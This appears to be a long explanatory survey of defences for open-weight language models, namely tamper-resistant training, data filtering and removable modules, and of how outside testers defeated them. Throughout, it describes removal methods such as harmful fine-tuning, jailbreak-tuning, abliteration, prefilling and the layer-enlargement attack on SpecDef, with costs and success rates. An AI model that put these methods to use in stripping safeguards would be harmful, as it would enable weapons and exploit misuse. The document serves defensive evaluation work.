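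Much of the difference comes from the scoring. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview about five months before its report, so a Chinese model could match it and still trail the best American systems by several months. Both organisations tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which only the developers and selected testers can arrange. An ordinary criminal would have to choose between a stripped GLM-5.3 and an American model with its safeguards on, and may find the open model more useful even if it is four months behind.

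## Can open weights be trained to resist tampering?

Developers can train an open model to make its safeguards harder to remove, but outside testers have repeatedly bypassed these defences with little effort. Some of the defences also make the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The defences are better at preventing accidental loss of refusals than at stopping a holder who wants to remove them.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Researchers therefore aim to raise C, the cost of removal, above what the model is worth to the holder. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ignore attackers who could pay a large part of the cost of pre-training, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

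### Steps, examples and attempts

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends making claims about tamper-resistant models as specific as the burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Researchers usually state the limit in training *steps*. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change once. The number of steps is a poor measure on its own because batch sizes differ. An attack of 2,000 steps with four examples each shows the model 8,000 examples, while one of 1,000 steps with 64 each shows it 64,000. The number of harmful examples and how often the attacker can start again with a fresh copy of the model also matter.

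Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether collecting the training examples is a real obstacle. The hypothetical firm from earlier would gain $3,000 by removing a model's refusals, with $600 of lost function and an expected penalty of $1,000, so a defence would have to push C above $1,400 to change its decision. If one attempt costs $20 and has a one in five chance of working, the firm needs five attempts on average, which cost $100. To raise that average above $1,400, the defence would have to cut the chance of success to less than one in 70.

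AI may also reduce the skill needed to remove safeguards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once a bad actor has a model that can do the necessary engineering, a defence can do little except make removal more expensive.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), borrows from *meta-learning*, in which researchers choose a model's starting weights according to how well the model will learn from them later. They use TAR to search for starting weights that make harmful training less effective.

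The developer first gives the model a safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. A program then copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. Next it adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a safer copy. It also checks the original model on harmless text and counteracts changes that would damage ordinary skills. Then it repeats the process with new simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds to protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge and 100 to protect refusals.

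In mathematical terms, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

**λₜ · E[Lₜ(attack(θ), Dₜ)] + λᵣ · Lᵣ(θ, Dᵣ)**

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces from θ. Lₜ, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attacked model is unsafe on the test material Dₜ. E is the average over simulated attacks. Lᵣ, the retain loss, is high when the model does badly on the harmless text Dᵣ. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

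The retain loss itself has two parts:

**Lᵣ = E[error(x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]**

The first part is the model's error in predicting a harmless text x. The second part is the squared distance between h(x), the model's activations on that text, and h₀(x), its activations on the same text before this stage of training. The second part penalizes changes in how the model represents harmless subjects.

A hypothetical choice between two sets of weights shows the trade-off. Set A has an Lₜ of 0.9 after an attack and an Lᵣ of 2.0. Set B is safer after an attack, with an Lₜ of 0.3, but worse at ordinary work, with an Lᵣ of 2.5. If λₜ is 4 and λᵣ is 1, A totals 5.6 and B totals 3.7, so training favours B, which has the lower total. If λₜ is 0.1 instead, A totals 2.09 and B totals 2.53, so training favours A. A developer can increase resistance by raising λₜ, but the model becomes worse at ordinary work.

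Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result 64 steps later would take far too much computing, so TAR treats the attack's change to the weights as fixed. It then calculates which adjustment would make the attacked copy safer and applies that adjustment to the original.

The choice of Lₜ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error shot up during the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about dangerous subjects, which eventually held the attacker back through the whole simulated attack. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

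The TAR experiments measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for expertise in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. After 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the version with TAR averaged 35.2 per cent. Versions with four other defences averaged between 61.3 and 66.0 per cent.

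TAR, the best-known defence, did much less to protect refusals, even in its developers' own tests. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model with TAR gave harmful answers to 63.9 per cent of jailbreak requests on average, against 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Noise, self-destruction and slower training

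Other defences, such as representation noising (RepNoise), do not simulate attacks. RepNoise trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce activations resembling random noise in every layer, which should leave no useful information for later training to build on. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

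A defence called SEAM is meant to make a model lose its general ability if somebody retrains it for harm. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works in terms of *gradients*. A gradient lists how fast an error rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let **g** be the gradient for harmful answers and **b** the gradient for ordinary tasks. A training step of size η on harmful answers changes the error on ordinary tasks by roughly

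**−η(g · b)**

Suppose the gradient of the ordinary error, **g**, is (3, 4) and the step size η is 0.01. If the gradient for harmful training, **b**, is also (3, 4), the product **g · b** is 25 and the ordinary error falls by 0.25, so harmful training also improves the model on ordinary tasks. Changing **b** to (−3, −4) makes the ordinary error rise by 0.25 instead. SEAM trains the model to make the two gradients point in directions as nearly opposite as possible. A holder who ruins the model through harmful training can still restore an intact copy.

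The third approach is to slow the attacker's training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by reshaping the weights so that the training error curves very steeply in some directions. The attacker then has to train in small steps, because large ones overshoot.

In a simple case, the error in one direction is ½Kx², where x is the distance from the best value and K is the curvature. A step of size η changes x to (1 − ηK)x, which is closer to zero only if η is less than 2/K. When K is 1, a step size of 0.5 halves the distance each time, so seven steps reduce it to less than 1 per cent of its starting value. If K is 10,000 in a second direction, the step size must stay below 0.0002, and at that size the first direction needs about 23,000 steps to make the same progress.

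Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, creates steep directions by multiplying some values in a few layers by a large number and adding layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. The procedure took less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters. With a multiplier of one million, Llama-3.1-8B broke down in every run when the researchers used a standard training method to restore its dangerous knowledge or remove its refusals. Smaller multipliers can make harmful training faster.

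The same paper proves that this kind of defence has a fundamental weakness. If the largest of the inflated values is M, an attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to M^(1/k) by giving the model up to k times as many layers. An M of 10,000 falls to 10 when k is 4. If the developer makes M 10,000 times larger, raising it to 100 million, the attacker only has to double k to 8 to get the same result. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so a cleverer version of SpecDef would probably have the same weakness.

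### What happened when outsiders tested them

In an early test of RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues reran the developers' own attacks five times each, randomly varying the order of the training examples. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the most successful run left the model with RepNoise almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks on its biology defence failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the most successful run of each attack reached more than 60 per cent. The developers' figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine, but a single run was not enough to reveal the failures.

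Averages can hide failures too. If 24 out of 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 28 per cent and the other two raise it to 65 per cent, the average is only 31 per cent, but an attacker who can try all 26 will use one of the two that worked.

Qi and colleagues also found evidence that the defences hid dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Training the TAR-defended model on biology text that it was supposed to remember brought back much of its accuracy on the dangerous questions. Training the RepNoise-defended model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Harmless text could not have taught the models this information, so it must still have been in the weights.

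Rosati and colleagues later counted the training steps needed to raise a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 60 per cent. With TAR, this took between 66 and 126 steps at four of five training speeds, compared with 10 to 30 for a model without any defence. At the slowest speed it took more than 500 steps, but an attacker can choose another speed. TAR therefore made recovery take roughly three to seven times as long, which is a real improvement but adds very little to the attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps.

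Such comparisons are difficult because each team has used its own attacks and measures. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. From each pairing they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without that limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that never refuses but is too damaged to help anybody.

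Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The undefended version reached 0.88, and TAR lowered that by 0.12, more than any other defence did.

The most effective attack, with an average score of 0.84, was a type of *jailbreak-tuning*, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, the cheaper method that Lermen and colleagues used on Llama 2. Two other types of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.79 and 0.76, and fine-tuning in several languages scored 0.76. An attack on the models' activations was less effective against the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The leading attacks scored so similarly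 that a holder would lose little by choosing the second or third best.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it for the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which Hossain and colleagues give that comparison. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

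The larger model was no safer. In a smaller set of trials without added defences, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defences assume that an attacker will train the model. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that involve no training. One was abliteration, and the other was *prefilling*, in which the user supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, the attacks raised the success rate against TAR and SEAM from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. (There was one exception to the low starting point: a model with TAR already answered 29 per cent of one set before any attack.)

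SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration. On three sets of harmful requests, the share that a protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered rose from 2 to 73 per cent, from 0 to 96 and from 1 to 93. This is to be expected, because SEAM's penalty takes effect only when an attacker follows the gradient for harmful answers, and abliteration doesn't use that gradient. TAR held up better, with 26, 62 and 33 per cent of requests answered on the same sets.

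These figures somewhat favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. When they used only one version, chosen in advance by testing on other requests, the success rates against SEAM were 58, 84 and 8 per cent. With ten versions, they were 70, 96 and 93 per cent. A holder with enough disk space for a few copies would therefore do nearly as well as with all 96.

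*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on training-free tampering, also criticises earlier tests for focusing on fine-tuning, even though manipulating a model's prompts or activations takes far fewer resources.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 per cent, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. With both TAR and ART, fine-tuning succeeded 43 per cent of the time and abliteration 67 per cent. Resistance to one type of attack doesn't automatically carry over to another, so a developer may have to simulate each type separately and will still miss any that nobody has thought of.

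Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require eliminating the harmful knowledge itself, which data filtering tries to keep out from the start.

### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, and a real attacker can easily take more. Simulating a long attack before every adjustment to the weights would be very slow. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method, PATCHER, that saves time by reusing each simulated attack.

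PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how much each weight changed. This list of changes is the *attack vector*, δ. PATCHER then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

**½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ)**

where L is the model's error in producing safe answers. If an attack lowers a weight from 0.8 to 0.5, its entry in δ is −0.3. When later training moves the original weight to 0.9, PATCHER checks that the model is safe with the weight at 0.9 and also at 0.6. It goes through the whole cycle 15 times, with a new simulated attack each time.

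The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The researchers attacked it for 2,000 steps, changing all its weights. Each step used four examples, and one in five examples overall was harmful. Afterwards, the version with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2 per cent of requests from a standard set, compared with 56.0 per cent for a version with ordinary safety training. Simulating attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Results improved quickly as the simulations lengthened to 300 steps, and more slowly after that.

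PATCHER was much weaker when the attacker's examples came from an unfamiliar source. With one such collection, the attack success rate was 71.4 per cent, only slightly below the 76.1 per cent for ordinary safety training. Real attackers choose their own examples, so this result is probably a better guide to PATCHER's performance against them than the 18.2 per cent. PATCHER also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

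The PATCHER paper reports that attacks on TAR succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time in its main test, far more often than attacks on a model with no special defence. But Hossain and colleagues found that TAR helped slightly or made no difference. PATCHER's developers applied TAR themselves to a small model, and may have got a poor result because TAR is hard to set up. Outside testers might have similar trouble with PATCHER. PATCHER's main tests don't include abliteration, and GLM-5.3 has about 500 times as many parameters as the model used in them.

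### The price in ordinary performance

A defence against tampering is valuable only if it leaves most of the model's ability intact. Tamirisa and colleagues note that replacing a model's weights with random numbers would make it perfectly resistant to tampering, but also useless. The table shows how much each of four defences reduces the model's ability, which attacks it withstood, and which got past it.

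| Defence | Effect on ordinary performance | What it withstood | What got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 47.4% | 66–126 steps of knowledge recovery at most training speeds | Repeated attempts; abliteration, in part |
| SEAM | MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 63.0% | Little: fine-tuning succeeded 73.4% of the time, against 76.6% without it | Fine-tuning; abliteration |
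| SpecDef | Changes of about 1 point or less on four general tests | All runs of standard fine-tuning, with a multiplier of one million | A knowledgeable attacker willing to enlarge the model |
| PATCHER | Little change in how well the model learned school mathematics | 2,000 small steps with familiar kinds of harmful examples | Unfamiliar harmful examples |

Estimates of how much TAR reduces a model's general performance vary widely. Its developers measured an average loss of 10.6 points on academic subjects unrelated to the dangerous ones. Kuo and colleagues, who trained their own version to protect refusals, measured a loss of 20.6 points on MMLU. Hossain and colleagues used weights that TAR's developers had published and saw the MMLU-Pro score drop from about 45 to 18 per cent, although 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. All three losses are large enough to put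 off ordinary users, who, like attackers, could download an undefended model of the same size instead.

A holder who removes the refusals from a defended model loses little else. Abliteration lowered the MMLU score of the model with SEAM from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent and slightly raised that of the model with TAR, from 47.4 to 48.4 per cent. L, the function lost through removal, is therefore still close to zero, although the defence has already burdened the developer and honest users.

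PATCHER and SpecDef add less overhead. PATCHER takes 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which is still short compared with pre-training. SpecDef takes almost no extra time and barely reduces the model's ability, so a developer could reasonably add it even though an expert can undo it.

### Accidental removal

Rosati and colleagues distinguish *safety* from *security*, which involves someone deliberately trying to defeat the defence. A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service has a safety problem. It won't run an attack five times to find the run that works best, or enlarge the model to get past SpecDef.

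Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that some defences could help such a company. They tried a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful, roughly what might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a firm's training material. Booster, tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the same tuned defences left every model with a score of 0.82 or higher.

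Booster is more like a nuclear weapon's strong link, which guards against lightning and short circuits, than its coded lock. A developer who advertised it as a lock would mislead people about who it can stop.

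## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out work better?

Removing a model's refusals is worthwhile only if the model can then provide useful information. Data filtering aims to prevent a model from learning about a few dangerous subjects by leaving texts about them out of its training data. Filtering has withstood much more retraining than most defences that developers add later, but someone with the right texts can still reverse it cheaply by training the model on them.

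Dombrowski and colleagues score a model by multiplying its compliance by its accuracy. Refusal training lowers compliance, while filtering lowers accuracy. Suppose a model stripped of its refusal training complies with 99 per cent of dangerous requests and answers 70 per cent of test questions correctly, which gives a score of 0.69. If filtering had cut its accuracy to 25 per cent, the score would be about 0.25, but guessing among four answers would give the same accuracy, so the holder's benefit, B, would be close to zero.

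### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on dangerous biology.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects such as making viruses more infectious. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92 per cent of the total, pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier processes the flagged documents and identifies the ones that are really about dangerous biology. Because it processes so few, it used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model.

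The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and dropped 4.96 per cent of that phase's documents. Such filters remove much harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of dangerous documents, only 44 per cent of those it flags are dangerous.

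O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. A model can score 46 per cent on these by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers made two harder versions. One kept 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the answer choices alone. The other had 1,076 questions and required the model to judge each answer without seeing the others.

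On the first version, the filtered models scored above chance, and *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous subjects, suppressed the knowledge more effectively than filtering did. On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores for common sense, reading or academic subjects other than biology.

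### Training the knowledge back in

Filtering showed its advantage when the researchers tried to undo it by training the models on the 24,453 dangerous documents. They went through the set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit breaking. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result less favourably, as a safeguard that 10,000 steps of training can reverse.

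Filtering also withstood accidental damage. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no knowledge of dangerous biology. A firm that fine-tunes a filtered model for customer service therefore has little reason to worry that the model will gain that knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is a weak barrier against a deliberate attacker. Four attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack would take close to 10 GPU hours, or about $50 at $5 per GPU hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

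They expect the training text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, but that estimate is uncertain, partly because an attacker wouldn't need the test questions. If the first group to retrain the model posts its copy online, others can use it without paying for the retraining, as with a stripped model.

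The computing needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $5,000. That is close to the $4,400 that Anthropic's first abliteration of GLM-5.3 cost.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how the effects of leaving out data change with model size. They trained protein language models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

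Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the researchers' prices, the retraining cost at most 13 cents for a model with 35 million parameters, about $15 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for the largest. The sequences are public, so an attacker would not have to buy them. But Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predict proteins, and nobody has established how much that ability would help someone design a dangerous virus.

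### Does filtering get stronger in larger models?

Several experiments suggest that filtering training data leaves a bigger gap in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual tokens, which can remove one medical sentence from an otherwise unrelated article.

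With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The factor of 7,000 overstates how much more computing an attacker needs, because the attacker starts with a model that already knows English and a good deal of biology. The amount of retraining needed to catch up with an unfiltered model is a better guide. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with *unlearning*, further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Reversing token filtering took 13 times as much text as reversing unlearning, but reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.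 O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents but found a tenfold advantage over circuit breaking, so the size of the advantage may depend on the subject, the model and the defence used for comparison.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After refusal training, models with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine refusal training with token filtering, but document filtering is less suitable.

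Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a more modest result from Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, while preserving its useful abilities.

### What released models leave out

Some developers already filter the training text for models they release. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for the open-weight gpt-oss models that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). However, Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. They add that developers often don't document how much text a filter removed, which makes it hard to find out why some filters work and others don't. Stella Biderman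 of EleutherAI, the research group behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid describing their training data because of competition and copyright.

The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as a test case because of this omission. Maiwald and colleagues cite evidence that training Evo 2 on the missing genomes improves some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability this restores.

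### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A holder can get round filtering without retraining by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

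O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. This is true when one paragraph answers the question, but it is less convincing for a novice who has 50 papers and doesn't understand them, or for an AI agent that searches the web and combines what it finds.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering fails when dangerous documents slip through, and it leaves the developer without a full version of the model for trusted users such as vaccine researchers. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training the model on the dangerous text too, but letting that text change only a chosen group of weights. The developer then deletes those weights before releasing the model.

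Shilov and colleagues used a version of this to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it, compared with 85 million and 92 million for two data filters and 13 million for unlearning. However, the model learned general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficiently.

The main advantage of putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once a group of weights specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to change those weights most. Roland and colleagues tested this with GRAM, which gives each dangerous subject its own module, by labelling only half of the training text. The model trained on filtered text ended up knowing as much about the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training. The GRAM model,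 with its modules removed, knew as much as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent. A single GRAM training run also produced five versions of the model with different subjects, using a fifth of the computation that filtering would need. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM, says it has not used the method in any Claude model or tested it on a model as large as the leading ones.

These methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that works on mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts, trains them on the dangerous subject while the original experts train on general text, and then removes the new ones.

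The unlearning method REX lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent and its MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, biology accuracy recovered to only 42.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent in a model treated with the best rival unlearning method.

This comparison overstates how well REX protects open weights. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the removable experts still attached, so that those experts could absorb dangerous knowledge, and then removed them. A holder who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so any new knowledge would go into the remaining weights. The fine-tuning text also contained no life sciences, whereas an attacker would choose text about dangerous biology.

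In another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts reduced biology accuracy only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, evidently because much of the knowledge had never moved into them. An ordinary unlearning step then reduced accuracy to 29.6 per cent, but fine-tuning raised it to 55.0.

### Unlearning followed by a fresh start

Unlearning is fragile because it changes what a model does more than what its weights contain. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with a model that knew English and Korean. They trained it to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost the same outputs. When trained on a little Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the model it had imitated learned it. A new model that started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly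 as the model that had never seen it.

This suggests a way to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer first suppresses the knowledge with unlearning, then trains a new model on the suppressed model's outputs (*distillation*). The new model learns to do what the suppressed model still does, but most of the hidden knowledge does not transfer.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old ones and then repairing the model by distillation:

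**θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN**

Here θ is a weight of the suppressed model, N is a random number, α sets how much of the old weight to erase, and β sets how much noise to add. If θ is 0.5, N is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. A larger α makes the knowledge harder to recover, but the repair then takes more compute.

At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered text, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. These results come from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, the method made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent. Lee and colleagues think the score fell because they did too little repair training,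 which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

### Skills that a filter cannot separate

Casper and colleagues conclude from the published tests that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on special knowledge, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

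The ability to find flaws in software is especially difficult to leave out. A model that can read code well enough to repair a bug can often find one to exploit, and it learns both skills from ordinary programming. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer. Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive from defensive hacking as an open question, and Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate skills that overlap this much.

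In an apparent counterexample, REX cut Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent, close to chance, while the MMLU score fell by less than 2 points. But the WMDP questions are multiple-choice, and a model could fail them and still write a working exploit. GLM-5.3 caused alarm because of the exploits it produced, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could write them.

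Even in biology, leaving out dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the points that REX's biology models lost.

### Absence and prohibition in weapons

A turret with an automatic mode that its army forbids is like a model with refusal training, because an order is enough to release the ability. A turret built without that mode is more like a model trained on filtered data. A commander under attack could not have switched the US Army's ATLAS turret to automatic, because someone would first have had to connect the trigger, and a unit in battle doesn't have time for that.

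Rebuilding is still possible, as with the boat that BAE Systems retrofitted, and it gets easier as the missing parts become common. Similarly, it becomes easier to teach a filtered model what it lacks when somebody publishes a good collection of the documents left out of its training.

Leaving a capability out also hinders honest users more than prohibiting its use does. An army that bought a gun without an automatic mode could not switch to one to fire faster at a swarm of drones. A vaccine researcher using a model trained on filtered data can work around the gap more easily by pasting the relevant papers into the prompt, but an attacker can do the same.

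## How often do people remove safeguards that come off easily?

Many people can remove a safeguard that comes off easily, but we can't infer from this how many will. Estimates of the share removed range from about 15 per cent for emission controls on American diesel pickups to 37 per cent for guards on German factory machines. Programmers turn off AI agents' requests for approval about as often. Nobody knows the share for open AI models, although people have published thousands of copies with the safeguards removed.

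### Guards on factory machines

Germany's workplace accident insurers wanted to know how often and why workers defeat guard switches and other protective devices on machines. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues asked about 1,000 safety experts for general estimates and investigated about 200 machines in detail.

Apfeld's (2011) lecture on the results, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports that the experts thought 14 per cent of protective devices were permanently out of action and another 23 per cent temporarily, which gives the often-quoted total of 37 per cent. Respondents to the questionnaire, which the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV has published, gave their opinion of each percentage, so the total is an informed guess. Inspectors may guess too high because they remember the worst factories, or too low because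 workers put a guard back before an inspection.

The detailed part of the study covered 202 metalworking machines on which inspectors had found a defeated guard. Defeating the guard typically took less than 12 minutes and required no materials. In 66 per cent of cases, nobody reversed the change. Workers defeated the guards to speed up production, see the process better, clear faults more easily or run the machine in a way the guard didn't allow. More than a fifth of the machines had already been involved in an accident or a near miss.

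According to DGUV, the great majority of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules, so old equipment was not the cause. Apfeld adds that the manufacturer had explained how to defeat the guard in 10 per cent of cases, and that 5 per cent of the machines came with a tool for doing it.

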